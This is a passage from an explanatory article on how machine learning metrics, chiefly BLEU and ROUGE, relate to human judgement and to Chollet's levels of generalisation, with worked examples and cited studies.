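# What BLEU, ROUGE, AUC, SSIM and FID measure, and why they do not show generalisation

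## Metrics, test sets and levels of generalisation

In machine learning, a metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs, usually together with target data, into a number. Researchers use metrics to compare systems, decide which changes to keep and report progress. The most common metrics include BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one, and ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation), which does much the same for summaries. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares an image with a target image, and FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones.

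Each of these metrics is a measurable proxy for a quality that people care about but cannot measure directly, such as the faithfulness of a translation. Readers often conclude from a good score that the system has generalised, meaning that it does well on cases its training data did not cover. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on the metric and at least as much on the data used to compute it.

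### Training and testing

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Success on those same examples is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones. A lookup table that stores every training question with its answer scores 100% on those questions but can't answer any others. Reproducing training examples instead of producing something new is called memorisation.

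Developers therefore divide the data before training starts. They train the model on one part and use the rest, the held-out test set, only to measure performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the convention to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it. Suppose a team trains a classifier on 800 of 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs and tests it on the other 200. If it labels 184 correctly, its accuracy is 184/200, or 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), about 1.9 percentage points, so the accuracy over all photographs of that kind probably lies between 88% and 96%.

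That range holds only for photographs of that kind. If the whole collection came from phone cameras in daylight and users later upload night-vision footage, the range does not apply to that footage. A systematic difference like this between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called a distribution shift. A random split cannot reveal it, because the training and test sets share the collection's peculiarities. For the same reason, a random split cannot reveal shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training and test data but not elsewhere. If most of the dogs in the collection stand on grass, a model can label green backgrounds "dog" and do as well on the test photographs as on the training ones.

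### Ability, task, data and metric

A benchmark is a shared test that teams run to compare results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, to show that a single score involves several separate things. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems. The test data are the problems in the collection. The metric is exact match, which awards a point when the model's final answer equals the stored one. People treat these four as one thing when they read "80% on GSM8K" as "80% of the way to mathematical reasoning".

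A score can misrepresent a model's ability for several reasons. The task may require more than the ability being measured. GSM8K problems, for example, also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model can lose points on either. The data may also represent the task badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Finally, the metric may mark correct answers as wrong, as when exact match gives no credit for "1/2" because the stored answer is "0.5".

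Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers face the same problem in measuring traits such as personality. Validity depends more on the claim made from a test's results than on the test itself. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths but are more guarded about using it to measure logical reasoning. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

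### Scoring against a reference

A sentence has many good translations, so there is no single right answer to check against, as there is in arithmetic. Metrics for translations, summaries and images therefore often compare the output with a reference, which is a human-made text or a real image. Professional translators write the references from scratch for WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose contests supply much of the evidence on metrics.

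Surface overlap is agreement in words or pixels, whether or not the meaning agrees. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" as "I don't speak Spanish!" The translation scores 25%, and the corrected version is "We don't speak Italian." If the correction is used as the reference, the bad translation shares two of its four words with it. These words, "don't speak", are a shared 2-gram, since an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The sentence "Italian is a language none of us knows" conveys the right meaning but shares only one word with the reference.

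Researchers use several kinds of metric to try to overcome this limitation. A learned metric computes the score with a trained model, often one fitted to human ratings. Other metrics, such as FID, compare outputs in a feature space, where a trained network represents each image or text as a list of numbers. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output, with or without a reference.

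### Single outputs, whole systems and rankings

Researchers also evaluate the metrics themselves, usually by checking how well a metric's scores agree with human ratings. This is called meta-evaluation. The level of agreement depends on what the metric is used for. It may be used to score a single output, for instance to flag a bad translation before a customer reads it, or to score a whole system, typically by averaging over many outputs. It may also be used only to rank systems, in which case only the order of the scores matters.

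Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, give the standard formula for rankings, pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sgn}(m_j - m_i) = \operatorname{sgn}(h_j - h_i)\right]$$

Here *P* is the set of pairs of systems, *m* is the metric's score and *h* the human score. Each pair counts 1 if the metric ranks its two systems in the same order as the human scores do, and 0 if not. Suppose human raters give scores of 80, 70 and 60 to systems A, B and C, and a metric gives them 31, 33 and 25. The metric orders A–C and B–C correctly and A–B wrongly, so its pairwise accuracy is 2/3. Soft pairwise accuracy replaces the 1 or 0 with a score for how closely the statistical confidence from the metric's scores matches that from the human ratings. If the human ratings yield a p-value of 0.02 for a pair and the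 metric's scores yield 0.40, the pair counts 1 − |0.02 − 0.40| = 0.62.

Single outputs are harder to score, partly because people disagree about them. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators rated the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. Averaging over hundreds of outputs cancels much of that noise and much of a metric's own random error.

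A metric can therefore be good at comparing systems but bad at scoring single passages. In the 2025 WMT contest, GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, tied for first place at identifying the better of two systems, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849 where references existed. On single passages it was in the eighteenth rank group, behind chrF, a simple count of shared character sequences. Lavie and colleagues found the strength of such old metrics surprising and did not establish the cause. In the 2026 results that the Tencent team reproduces, the leading model judges beat chrF on both systems and single passages, but the organisers had changed the single-passage statistic, so the two years are not directly comparable.

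The choice of correlation statistic can change which metric appears better. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examines a metric that takes only the source text as input. When all English–German translations in the 2024 contest were pooled, its scores had a correlation of 0.262 with human ratings, compared with 0.149 for BLEU. Difficult passages tend to get worse translations from every system, so a metric can correlate with the ratings by estimating difficulty alone. When only translations of the same passage were compared, the correlation fell to zero for the source-only metric and was 0.151 for BLEU.

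Conclusions about a metric also depend on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that outlier systems often make those conclusions falsely confident. Human ratings also measure more than one quality. Shayegh and colleagues split them into adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally), and found that the two disagreed about which system was better in 26% to 33% of pairs. A metric that gives each system a single score cannot match both ratings on those pairs.

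### Chollet's levels of generalisation

All of this concerns whether a metric scores outputs as people would. How far a system's competence reaches is a separate matter, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a scale for it. François Chollet, then at Google, defined generalisation informally as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and distinguished these degrees:

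- No generalisation: the system faces no uncertainty. A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible continuation plays perfectly, but no position on the board is news to it.
- Local generalisation: the system handles new cases of a known kind, after training on a dense sample of that kind. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not processed before is Chollet's example.
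- Broad generalisation: the system handles a range of related tasks and settings without further human help, including situations that its makers could not have foreseen. A household robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation: the system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. Humans do this. People solve problems in linear algebra, although nothing of the sort guided the evolution of their brains.

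This scale can be used to judge how high a level of generalisation a good score on BLEU, ROUGE, AUC, SSIM, FID or one of their successors could show. A higher score does not by itself mean a higher level. If the cat-and-dog classifier improved from 92% to 99% on its held-out photographs, that would show better local generalisation but would not be evidence of broad generalisation.

Chollet argues for this with the example of a table that stores past situations with the right action for each, and answers any new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. The table generalises locally, and its rule for "nearest" fixes in advance how far. With unlimited data it could still master any video game. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, which he says developers can also do by building in their own knowledge of the task. His main practical example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players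 at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation. That was a judgement about the systems of the time, and current ones need tests of their own. The scale is also only qualitative: nothing in it fixes where one "kind" of case ends and the next begins, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a classifier that moves from photographs to drawings has generalised locally or broadly. (Chollet also proposed a formal measure, based on how efficiently a system acquires skill, and a set of puzzles called ARC.)

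Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which requires only that the system has not met a case before, from developer-aware generalisation, which requires that its developers have not met it either. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program can solve puzzles of that type that it has never met, but only because the engineer had already worked out how. A held-out test set tests only system-centric generalisation. Benchmarks that combine many tasks have the same limit when the tasks are public, because developers can prepare for each one.

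With large language models, it is hard to establish even whether a question is new to the system. Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024), in *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, point to the amount of training data and the secrecy around some models. A model can also answer a question without having the general ability, even if the training data contains no exact copy of that question. Melanie Mitchell describes this as "approximate retrieval", in which the model pieces an answer together from similar questions and answers, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a NeurIPS 2025 lecture.

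### Two ways for a metric to fail

People often ask whether a high-scoring system understands what it is doing. "Understanding" here refers only to what a test could reveal, such as whether the system still answers correctly when the wording, the setting or the type of problem changes. It implies nothing about inner experience.

Even on that modest reading, a metric can fail in two ways. It can misjudge outputs, scoring a bad one high or a good one low. A word count would score the "Spanish" translation above too highly, and more sophisticated metrics can make the same kind of error. Researchers who built special test cases for the 2025 WMT contest found that automatic metrics could still overrate fluent text with irrelevant content.

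A metric can also judge every output correctly on data that do not require generalisation. Mitchell retells the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The answers were right, and a 1904 investigation declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answer, and the horse failed. It had been reading questioners' faces to know when to stop tapping. Counting correct answers was a good metric, but the horse could pass the original tests without doing arithmetic.

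Exact match on GSM8K can have the same problem. If a test problem was in the training data, a model can recite the answer, which is rightly marked correct. Bean and colleagues report that models perform significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and think such contamination is the likely cause.

The two failures need different repairs. Replacing exact match with faultless human graders would not have lowered the score of a model that had memorised the answers, because the answers were right. New questions would have lowered it, but they would not fix a metric that does not distinguish good translations from bad ones. Developers can make either failure worse by selecting systems for their scores. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

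Local generalisation is also enough for some uses. Chollet grants that performance on a specific task is an appropriate measure when handling that task, as specified, is the whole aim. A classifier that will only ever sort the same two kinds of photograph from the same camera does not need to handle unfamiliar tasks or settings, so a score of 92% on a held-out test set is close to the measure its owner needs.

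## BLEU: counting shared word sequences in translations

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 because human ratings of machine translation were slow and expensive, and developers needed feedback on every small change to a system. They said BLEU would help developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and measured closeness by counting the word sequences, or n-grams, that the two share.

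The original evidence for BLEU was also modest. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) recount in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did, and scored human translations higher than machine ones. Five systems is a very small sample, and in 2002 it was not hard to tell human translations from machine ones.

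### The formula

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can give a bad translation a high score. If the output is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "the cat is on the mat", all seven output words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that each n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

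For each n from 1 to 4, the clipped precision over a whole test set is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{S}\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count}_S(g),\ \text{ref}_S(g)\big)}{\sum_{S}\sum_{g}\text{count}_S(g)}$$

where *S* runs over the output sentences and *g* over the different n-grams in each sentence. Count is the number of times *g* occurs in the output sentence, and ref is the highest number of times it occurs in any one of that sentence's references. The sums come before the division, so the BLEU of a test set is not the average of its sentences' scores.

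Precision alone would favour very short outputs, which have few chances to go wrong. A brevity penalty offsets this. If *c* is the total length of the outputs and *r* the total length of the references (taking, for each sentence, the reference closest in length to the output), then

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

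The fourth root of the product of the four precisions is their geometric mean, so BLEU is zero if any one of them is zero. BLEU lies between 0 and 1, and most papers multiply it by 100.

### A wrong word and a correct paraphrase

Suppose a 13-word reference translation reads "the committee said that the drug is not safe for children under five". One system produces the same sentence but with "now" instead of "not", so its translation wrongly describes the drug as safe. Another system writes "the panel judged the medicine unsafe for under-fives", which is correct.

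| | "... the drug is now safe ..." | "the panel judged ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Shared single words | 12/13 | 3/8 |
| Shared 2-grams | 10/12 | 0/7 |
| Shared 3-grams | 8/11 | 0/6 |
| Shared 4-grams | 6/10 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 76 | 0 |

Programs that score single sentences often avoid the zero by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the counts. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for 2-grams and longer. This raises the score of the correct paraphrase to about 10 and that of the dangerous sentence to 78, so the dangerous sentence still scores higher.

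Replacing "drug" with "medicine" in the reference preserves its meaning, while replacing "not" with "now" reverses it, yet both edits give the same four fractions and a score of 76. Replacing the last word, "five", with "fifteen" gives 91, because a changed word at the end breaks only four n-grams, whereas one in the middle breaks up to ten (one single word, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams). The drop in score depends on where the changed word stands, not on how much it matters to the meaning. The fragment "the drug is not safe" has perfect precision and gives the right warning, but it scores only 20 because of the brevity penalty.

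### How many sentences share a score

Callison-Burch and colleagues asked how much an output could change without affecting its BLEU score. They took a real machine translation from a 2005 contest run by NIST, the US standards institute: a garbled sentence about a prisoner who appeared calm on the way to a plane. It has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its 2-grams occur in one of the four references. Wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching 2-gram, the sentence can be cut. The pieces can then go in any order without the loss of a single match. With *k* words and *b* matching 2-grams there are *k* − *b* pieces, and so at least

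$$(k-b)! = (18-10)! = 40{,}320$$

orderings that score no lower. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some longer sentences from the same contest, the number of orderings exceeded 10⁷³.

Words that match none of the references can also be swapped for other unmatched words without changing the score. The output contained "when" and "taken", which were in none of the references, and the researchers pointed out that "black" and "helicopters" would have scored just as well in their place. Leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the".

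These rearrangements are artificial, since no translation system is designed to produce them. The number of possible orderings also falls quickly as outputs get closer to a reference. The "now safe" sentence above breaks into three pieces, which allow only 3! = 6 orderings. Scrambled word order is therefore a minor worry for today's better systems, and a fluent sentence with one seriously wrong word is the more relevant failure. The factorial argument still shows that a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee a better translation, but whether that matters in practice depends on which systems people compare.

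### Systems that BLEU misranked

In the same 2005 contest, judges rated Arabic-to-English translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, and the entry they placed first came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared one of its sentences with the same sentence as translated by the system that came second by BLEU. In the reference translation, an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. The entry that the judges preferred had "will not attend" instead of "would boycott" and "interfering" instead of "meddling", and received adequacy scores of 5 and 4. The other system's version left out the boycott and received 3 and 2, but it matched 27 single words, against 24 for the better translation.

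Across the seven entries the researchers had scores for, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy (R² = 0.14). Excluding the misranked entry raised this to 87%, and raised the figure for fluency from 0.2% to 74%. The misranked entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among alternative machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU.

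The researchers ran a second comparison without a partly human entry, since such an entry might seem too unusual to count. They compared Systran, a commercial system based on handwritten rules, with two statistical systems for French-to-English translation of European Parliament proceedings. They trained one statistical system on the full data, 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on only 1/64 of it, a fraction they chose so that its BLEU score would be just above Systran's. Systran therefore had the lowest BLEU score of the three on 2,000 held-out sentence pairs. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

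Callison-Burch and colleagues attributed the mismatch to differences in translation strategy. The choice of data may also have contributed. Both statistical systems were trained on translations from the same parliament as the references, so they, unlike Systran, could pick up its habitual phrasing. If so, part of their BLEU advantage came from matching that phrasing, which would help little on other kinds of text.

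### Agreement with human ratings across many studies

The result of a single contest can be a fluke in either direction. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers that compared BLEU with human evaluation and extracted 284 correlations from 34 of them. He borrowed the method from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a convenient substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of the outcome patients care about. A German agency that assesses medical treatments takes such substitutes seriously only when their correlation with the real outcome is about 0.70 or more. Reiter used the same threshold, classing correlations of 0.85 and above as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything lower as low.

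BLEU mostly passed only when it was used to compare whole machine translation systems. Correlations were poor for single translated texts. They were also poor for other kinds of generated text, whether BLEU scored single texts or whole systems.

The results varied widely even within translation. Ten papers reported on the same task, translating news between German and English at the annual WMT contests from 2007 to 2016. For German to English, the correlation was below 0.70 in each of the first six years, with a low of 0.12, and at least 0.83 in each of the last four. For English to German, it ranged from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013, then fell to 0.22 in 2014. The correlation reached the threshold in only two of the ten years. The organisers changed the correlation statistic in 2014, so the earlier and later years are not strictly comparable. Mathur and colleagues suggest that strong rule-based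 systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores, lowered the early correlations, and that the correlations rose as those systems dropped out. That would fit the Systran result, and would mean that the correlations rose because the competing systems became more alike.

Reiter also objected that the human evaluations were themselves substitutes, a problem that better correlations wouldn't solve. Paid raters, crowd workers or the researchers judged sentences in artificial conditions, and none of the 34 papers measured the effect on real users. Only one compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and every correlation in it was low or negative.

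High correlations can also mislead. Mathur and colleagues' earlier finding that outlier systems inflate them came from the 2019 WMT data. If nine systems are about equally good and a tenth is much worse, almost any metric will give the tenth a low score, and that one point can produce a high correlation even if the metric orders the other nine at random. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by their human scores, using a median-based rule so that the outliers would not distort the test, and recalculated the correlations without them.

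For English to German, removing 2 outliers from the 22 systems reduced BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, removing 2 of 11 reduced it from 0.85 to 0.58. For Gujarati to English, removing the outlier raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had overrated that system. Another metric, which compares the output only with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92 on the English-to-German data with the outliers and −0.01 without them. Researchers would normally take a correlation above 0.9 as strong support for a metric, but this metric could not order the remaining 20 systems.

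### Choosing between two systems

Developers usually need to know whether a new version is better than the old one, rather than how well BLEU correlates with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues therefore also compared BLEU with human ratings on 1,362 pairs of systems. Human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half the pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points. Most published improvements are of 1 to 2 points. Even when the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. The opposite error was just as common, with people preferring one system in about half the pairs where BLEU showed no significant difference.

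Kocmi and colleagues (2021) studied the same decision on a much larger scale, with 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. They tested how often each metric's scores favoured the system that people preferred. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

Recent comparisons involve much stronger systems, but most are small. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), one annotator per direction ranked three systems' translations of 100 sentences between Spanish and Esperanto. BLEU matched the annotator's preference between two translations in 66.8% of comparisons into Spanish, but in only 52.2% into Esperanto. Guessing would give 50%, and with fewer than 300 comparisons in each direction, 52.2% is statistically indistinguishable from that. MetricX, a learned metric with no Esperanto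 in its fine-tuning data, matched the annotator's preference in 70.8% and 66.3% of comparisons, respectively.

This test used single sentences, and BLEU was never a good tool for those. It did better on whole systems. In the Esperanto study, BLEU and the other automatic metrics ranked the systems in broadly similar orders, and the annotators also preferred the top-ranked system family.

BLEU can still misrank whole systems when there are only a few good ones to compare. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on two West African languages. For Hausa, human raters put GPT-4o first with 4.46 and Claude second with 4.19, but BLEU scored Claude higher, at 15.75 to GPT-4o's 14.19. For Fongbe, BLEU and the raters agreed that Gemini was best. The raters scored the other two almost equally, at 1.05 and 1.03, but their BLEU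 scores were 1.87 and 4.97. Many papers would report a 3-point BLEU gap as a clear improvement, but here it corresponded to no visible difference in quality. Three systems per language are too few to establish how often BLEU and human raters disagree in this way.

### The case for BLEU

Much of this evidence concerns uses that BLEU's designers did not intend. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that the designers meant it for large documents with several references, whereas researchers commonly apply it to single sentences with one reference. Defenders can also reasonably argue that BLEU works best for comparing similar systems, costs little to run and is reproducible.

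Scoring a whole test set helps, because averaging cancels much of the bad luck with single words, such as "medicine" where the translator wrote "drug". But a system whose style consistently differs from that of the references, as Systran's did, still loses points on every sentence. Large test sets also hide rare but serious errors. If a system reproduces 1,000 references of 13 words each, except that it writes "now" for "not" in the drug warning, its BLEU falls from 100 to about 99.98. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore advise against using BLEU to monitor changes that affect only a few sentences.

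More references help with paraphrases. If the sentence about the panel and the under-fives were added as a second reference, its score as a translation would rise from 0 to 100. The "now safe" sentence would stay at 76, because an extra reference can add matches but not remove them. Extra references therefore can't correct the scores of bad translations that score high. Having four references per sentence also didn't prevent the misranking in the 2005 contest, and in recent years most test sets have had only one.

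The 2005 results give good support for the restriction to similar systems, with an R² of 0.87 among the six statistical entries. Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems of the same type. They also accepted it as a target for tuning until something better was available, though that use has its own problems. But comparing only systems of similar design may not be enough. When Mathur and colleagues limited their pairs to neural systems submitted by researchers, they found the same pattern of errors as before.

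Anyone can recompute a BLEU score in seconds, and BLEU uses no trained model that a company might update or withdraw. But two programs can give different scores for the same output because they split text into words differently. In the 2019 data, with the two outliers removed, one implementation of BLEU had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of English-to-German systems and another had 0.42. A standard program called sacreBLEU largely solves this problem, provided that everyone uses it with the same settings.

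Perhaps the best modern argument for cheap metrics gives up the idea that they can replace people. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use them to get more out of a small number of human ratings. Suppose that raters score two systems on *L* passages, while a metric scores both systems on those passages and on *U* others. Let *h* be the difference between the systems' human scores on a passage and *m* the difference between their metric scores. The estimated difference in quality is then

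$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(h_j - \lambda m_j\right) + \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} m_j$$

The second term is the metric's score on the unrated passages, multiplied by a weight λ. The first term uses the human ratings to correct it. If the metric is biased towards one system, that bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average.

The number of human ratings this saves depends on the correlation between *h* and *m*. When there are far more unrated than rated passages, the share saved is roughly the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 would save about 9% of the ratings and a correlation of 0.6 about 36%. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translations from 2024, adding BLEU to the human ratings narrowed the 95% confidence intervals, which still contained the true difference about 95% of the time. MetricX narrowed them considerably more, so anyone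 who can run a learned metric has little reason to prefer BLEU here.

### Open-ended text

BLEU assumes that text closer to a reference is better, but whether that holds depends on the task. A source sentence limits what a correct translation can say, so two professional translations usually share much of their wording. A request for advice or a story allows far more answers, and a good one may have almost nothing in common with the reference. Longer test sets do not help, because this mismatch affects every item, and no practical number of references could cover all the acceptable answers. The mismatch is the most likely explanation for the poor correlations that Reiter found outside translation. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) also reports that word-overlap metrics are weak at scoring accurate text that differs from the reference.

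BLEU can do well on free-text tasks where the answers are fairly constrained. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a collection of questions about local knowledge, BLEU scores for whole systems had a correlation above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness on text questions. Many of the answers consisted largely of names, which are either right or wrong. The correlation was much weaker for questions about images and for individual answers.

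In *BenGER* (2026), BLEU scores for 45 solutions to problems in German law had a correlation of 0.70 with human markers' grades, compared with 0.32 for a measure of sentence similarity in a feature space. Legal answers must use set terms in a set order, which favours measures of word overlap. The markers also graded against the same model solution that BLEU used as its reference, so some agreement was to be expected. Longer solutions tended to get both higher grades and higher BLEU scores, and controlling for length weakened the correlation but did not remove it. These results suggest that before using BLEU outside translation, a developer should ask how much the wording of a correct answer is fixed, as it largely is for names and legal formulas.

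### Strong modern systems

Word overlap was informative when translation systems were bad. A translation that missed half the content also missed half the words, and the gap between a poor system and a fair one was much larger than the noise from synonyms. Strong systems make few errors that matter, and most of their remaining differences from the reference are legitimate choices of wording. BLEU penalises these choices and the errors alike.

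Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested this on works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated 20 paragraphs, half from a treatise with two published English translations and half from a book of drug recipes that no one had translated into English. Specialists marked errors in all 60 outputs without a reference translation and deducted points according to severity. Translations of the treatise averaged 95.2 out of 100. Those of the recipes averaged 79.9, mainly because translations of two passages full of rare terms were catastrophically wrong.

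On the recipes, where quality varied widely, automatic metrics correlated moderately with the specialists' scores. None of the seven metrics, including BLEU, could distinguish between the good translations. The researchers used both published translations of the treatise as references, so having more than one reference did not solve the problem.

It is less certain that BLEU gets steadily worse as systems improve. Mathur and colleagues tested this on the 2019 data by calculating correlations for groups of four systems at a time. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. Such swings come from comparing a few systems of nearly equal quality, and they appeared among weak systems as well as strong ones. A low correlation among the leading systems may therefore partly reflect noise in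 the human ratings. Even so, BLEU gives little help to a developer choosing between two leading systems of nearly equal quality.

The organisers of the 2022 WMT metrics contest recommended moving beyond overlap metrics, but *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that BLEU remains in wide use. BLEU is still a reasonable way to catch faults during development. If a change to a system cuts its score from 35 to 12, something has almost certainly broken, and the developer finds out in seconds. A rise from 35 to 36 is very weak evidence that the translations have improved, and even weaker evidence of how the system would handle a kind of text that the test set does not contain.

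## ROUGE: counting shared words in summaries and answers

ROUGE mostly measures how much of a reference appears in an output, whereas BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries against human-written ones. It is still the usual choice, and *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it in 79% of the recent conference papers on summarisation it surveyed. Researchers have also used ROUGE to label a language model's answers as right or wrong, with worse results.

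### Recall, precision and word order

ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams and clips the counts as BLEU does. For a summary *S* and a reference *R*,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(S(g),R(g)\big)}{\sum_g R(g)} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(S(g),R(g)\big)}{\sum_g S(g)} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

where *S*(*g*) and *R*(*g*) are the number of times the n-gram *g* occurs in each text.

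ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing its length by the number of words in the reference gives recall, and dividing by the number in the summary gives precision. Lin's package also included ROUGE-W, which favours unbroken runs of words, and ROUGE-S, which counts shared ordered pairs of words.

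Recall suits summaries because every summary leaves things out, and the main concern is whether it keeps what a human writer thought important. But recall alone would favour long summaries, since a copy of the whole article would contain most of the reference's words. Early contests prevented this by limiting length. *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* (Schluter, 2017) examined data from a 2004 contest with a limit of 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words. Where systems choose their own length, researchers usually report F₁, because it includes precision, which falls when a summary is padded.

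### A false date and a correct rewording

Suppose the reference is the 12-word sentence "the museum opened in 1998 and closed after a fire in 2011". One system writes the same sentence with 1989 instead of 1998. Another writes "a 2011 blaze shut the museum, 13 years after its launch", which is correct.

| | "... opened in 1989 ..." | "a 2011 blaze ..." |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 11/12 | 5/12 |
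| ROUGE-1 precision | 11/12 | 5/11 |
| ROUGE-1 F₁ | 92 | 43 |
| Longest common subsequence | 11 words | 3 words ("the museum after") |
| ROUGE-L F₁ | 92 | 26 |

The rewording scores lower on ROUGE-L than on ROUGE-1 because it gives the events in a different order. A third summary, "the museum closed after a fire in 2011", is true but leaves out the museum's opening. Its F₁ is 80 on both measures. A system therefore loses more by omitting the opening date than by getting it wrong, because the omission drops four of the reference's words and the wrong date drops one.

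### How well human summaries score

Two people who summarise the same article choose different facts as well as different words. Test sets with several references allow for this, and a summary's scores against them are usually averaged. As Schluter points out, no summary can then average 100% unless the references all contain the same n-grams. Suppose the museum sentence and its correct rewording are both references. A summary identical to the museum sentence has a ROUGE-1 recall of 100% against that reference and 5/11, or 45%, against the rewording, for an average of 73%.

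Schluter scored each human summary in the 2004 contest data against the other three written for the same articles. The human summaries averaged 39.92 on ROUGE-1 and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. Casola and colleagues did the same on three datasets, where human summaries averaged between 25 and 29 on ROUGE-L.

The highest attainable score also varies between datasets. Schluter built summaries from sentences in the source documents, using the references to choose sentences that would maximise ROUGE-1. These summaries scored only about 50 on the news articles, compared with 64 on Wikipedia articles and 84 on court judgments, where summaries could run to 805 words. A score of 50 is therefore close to the limit for a system that copies sentences from the news articles, but poor for one that copies them from the judgments.

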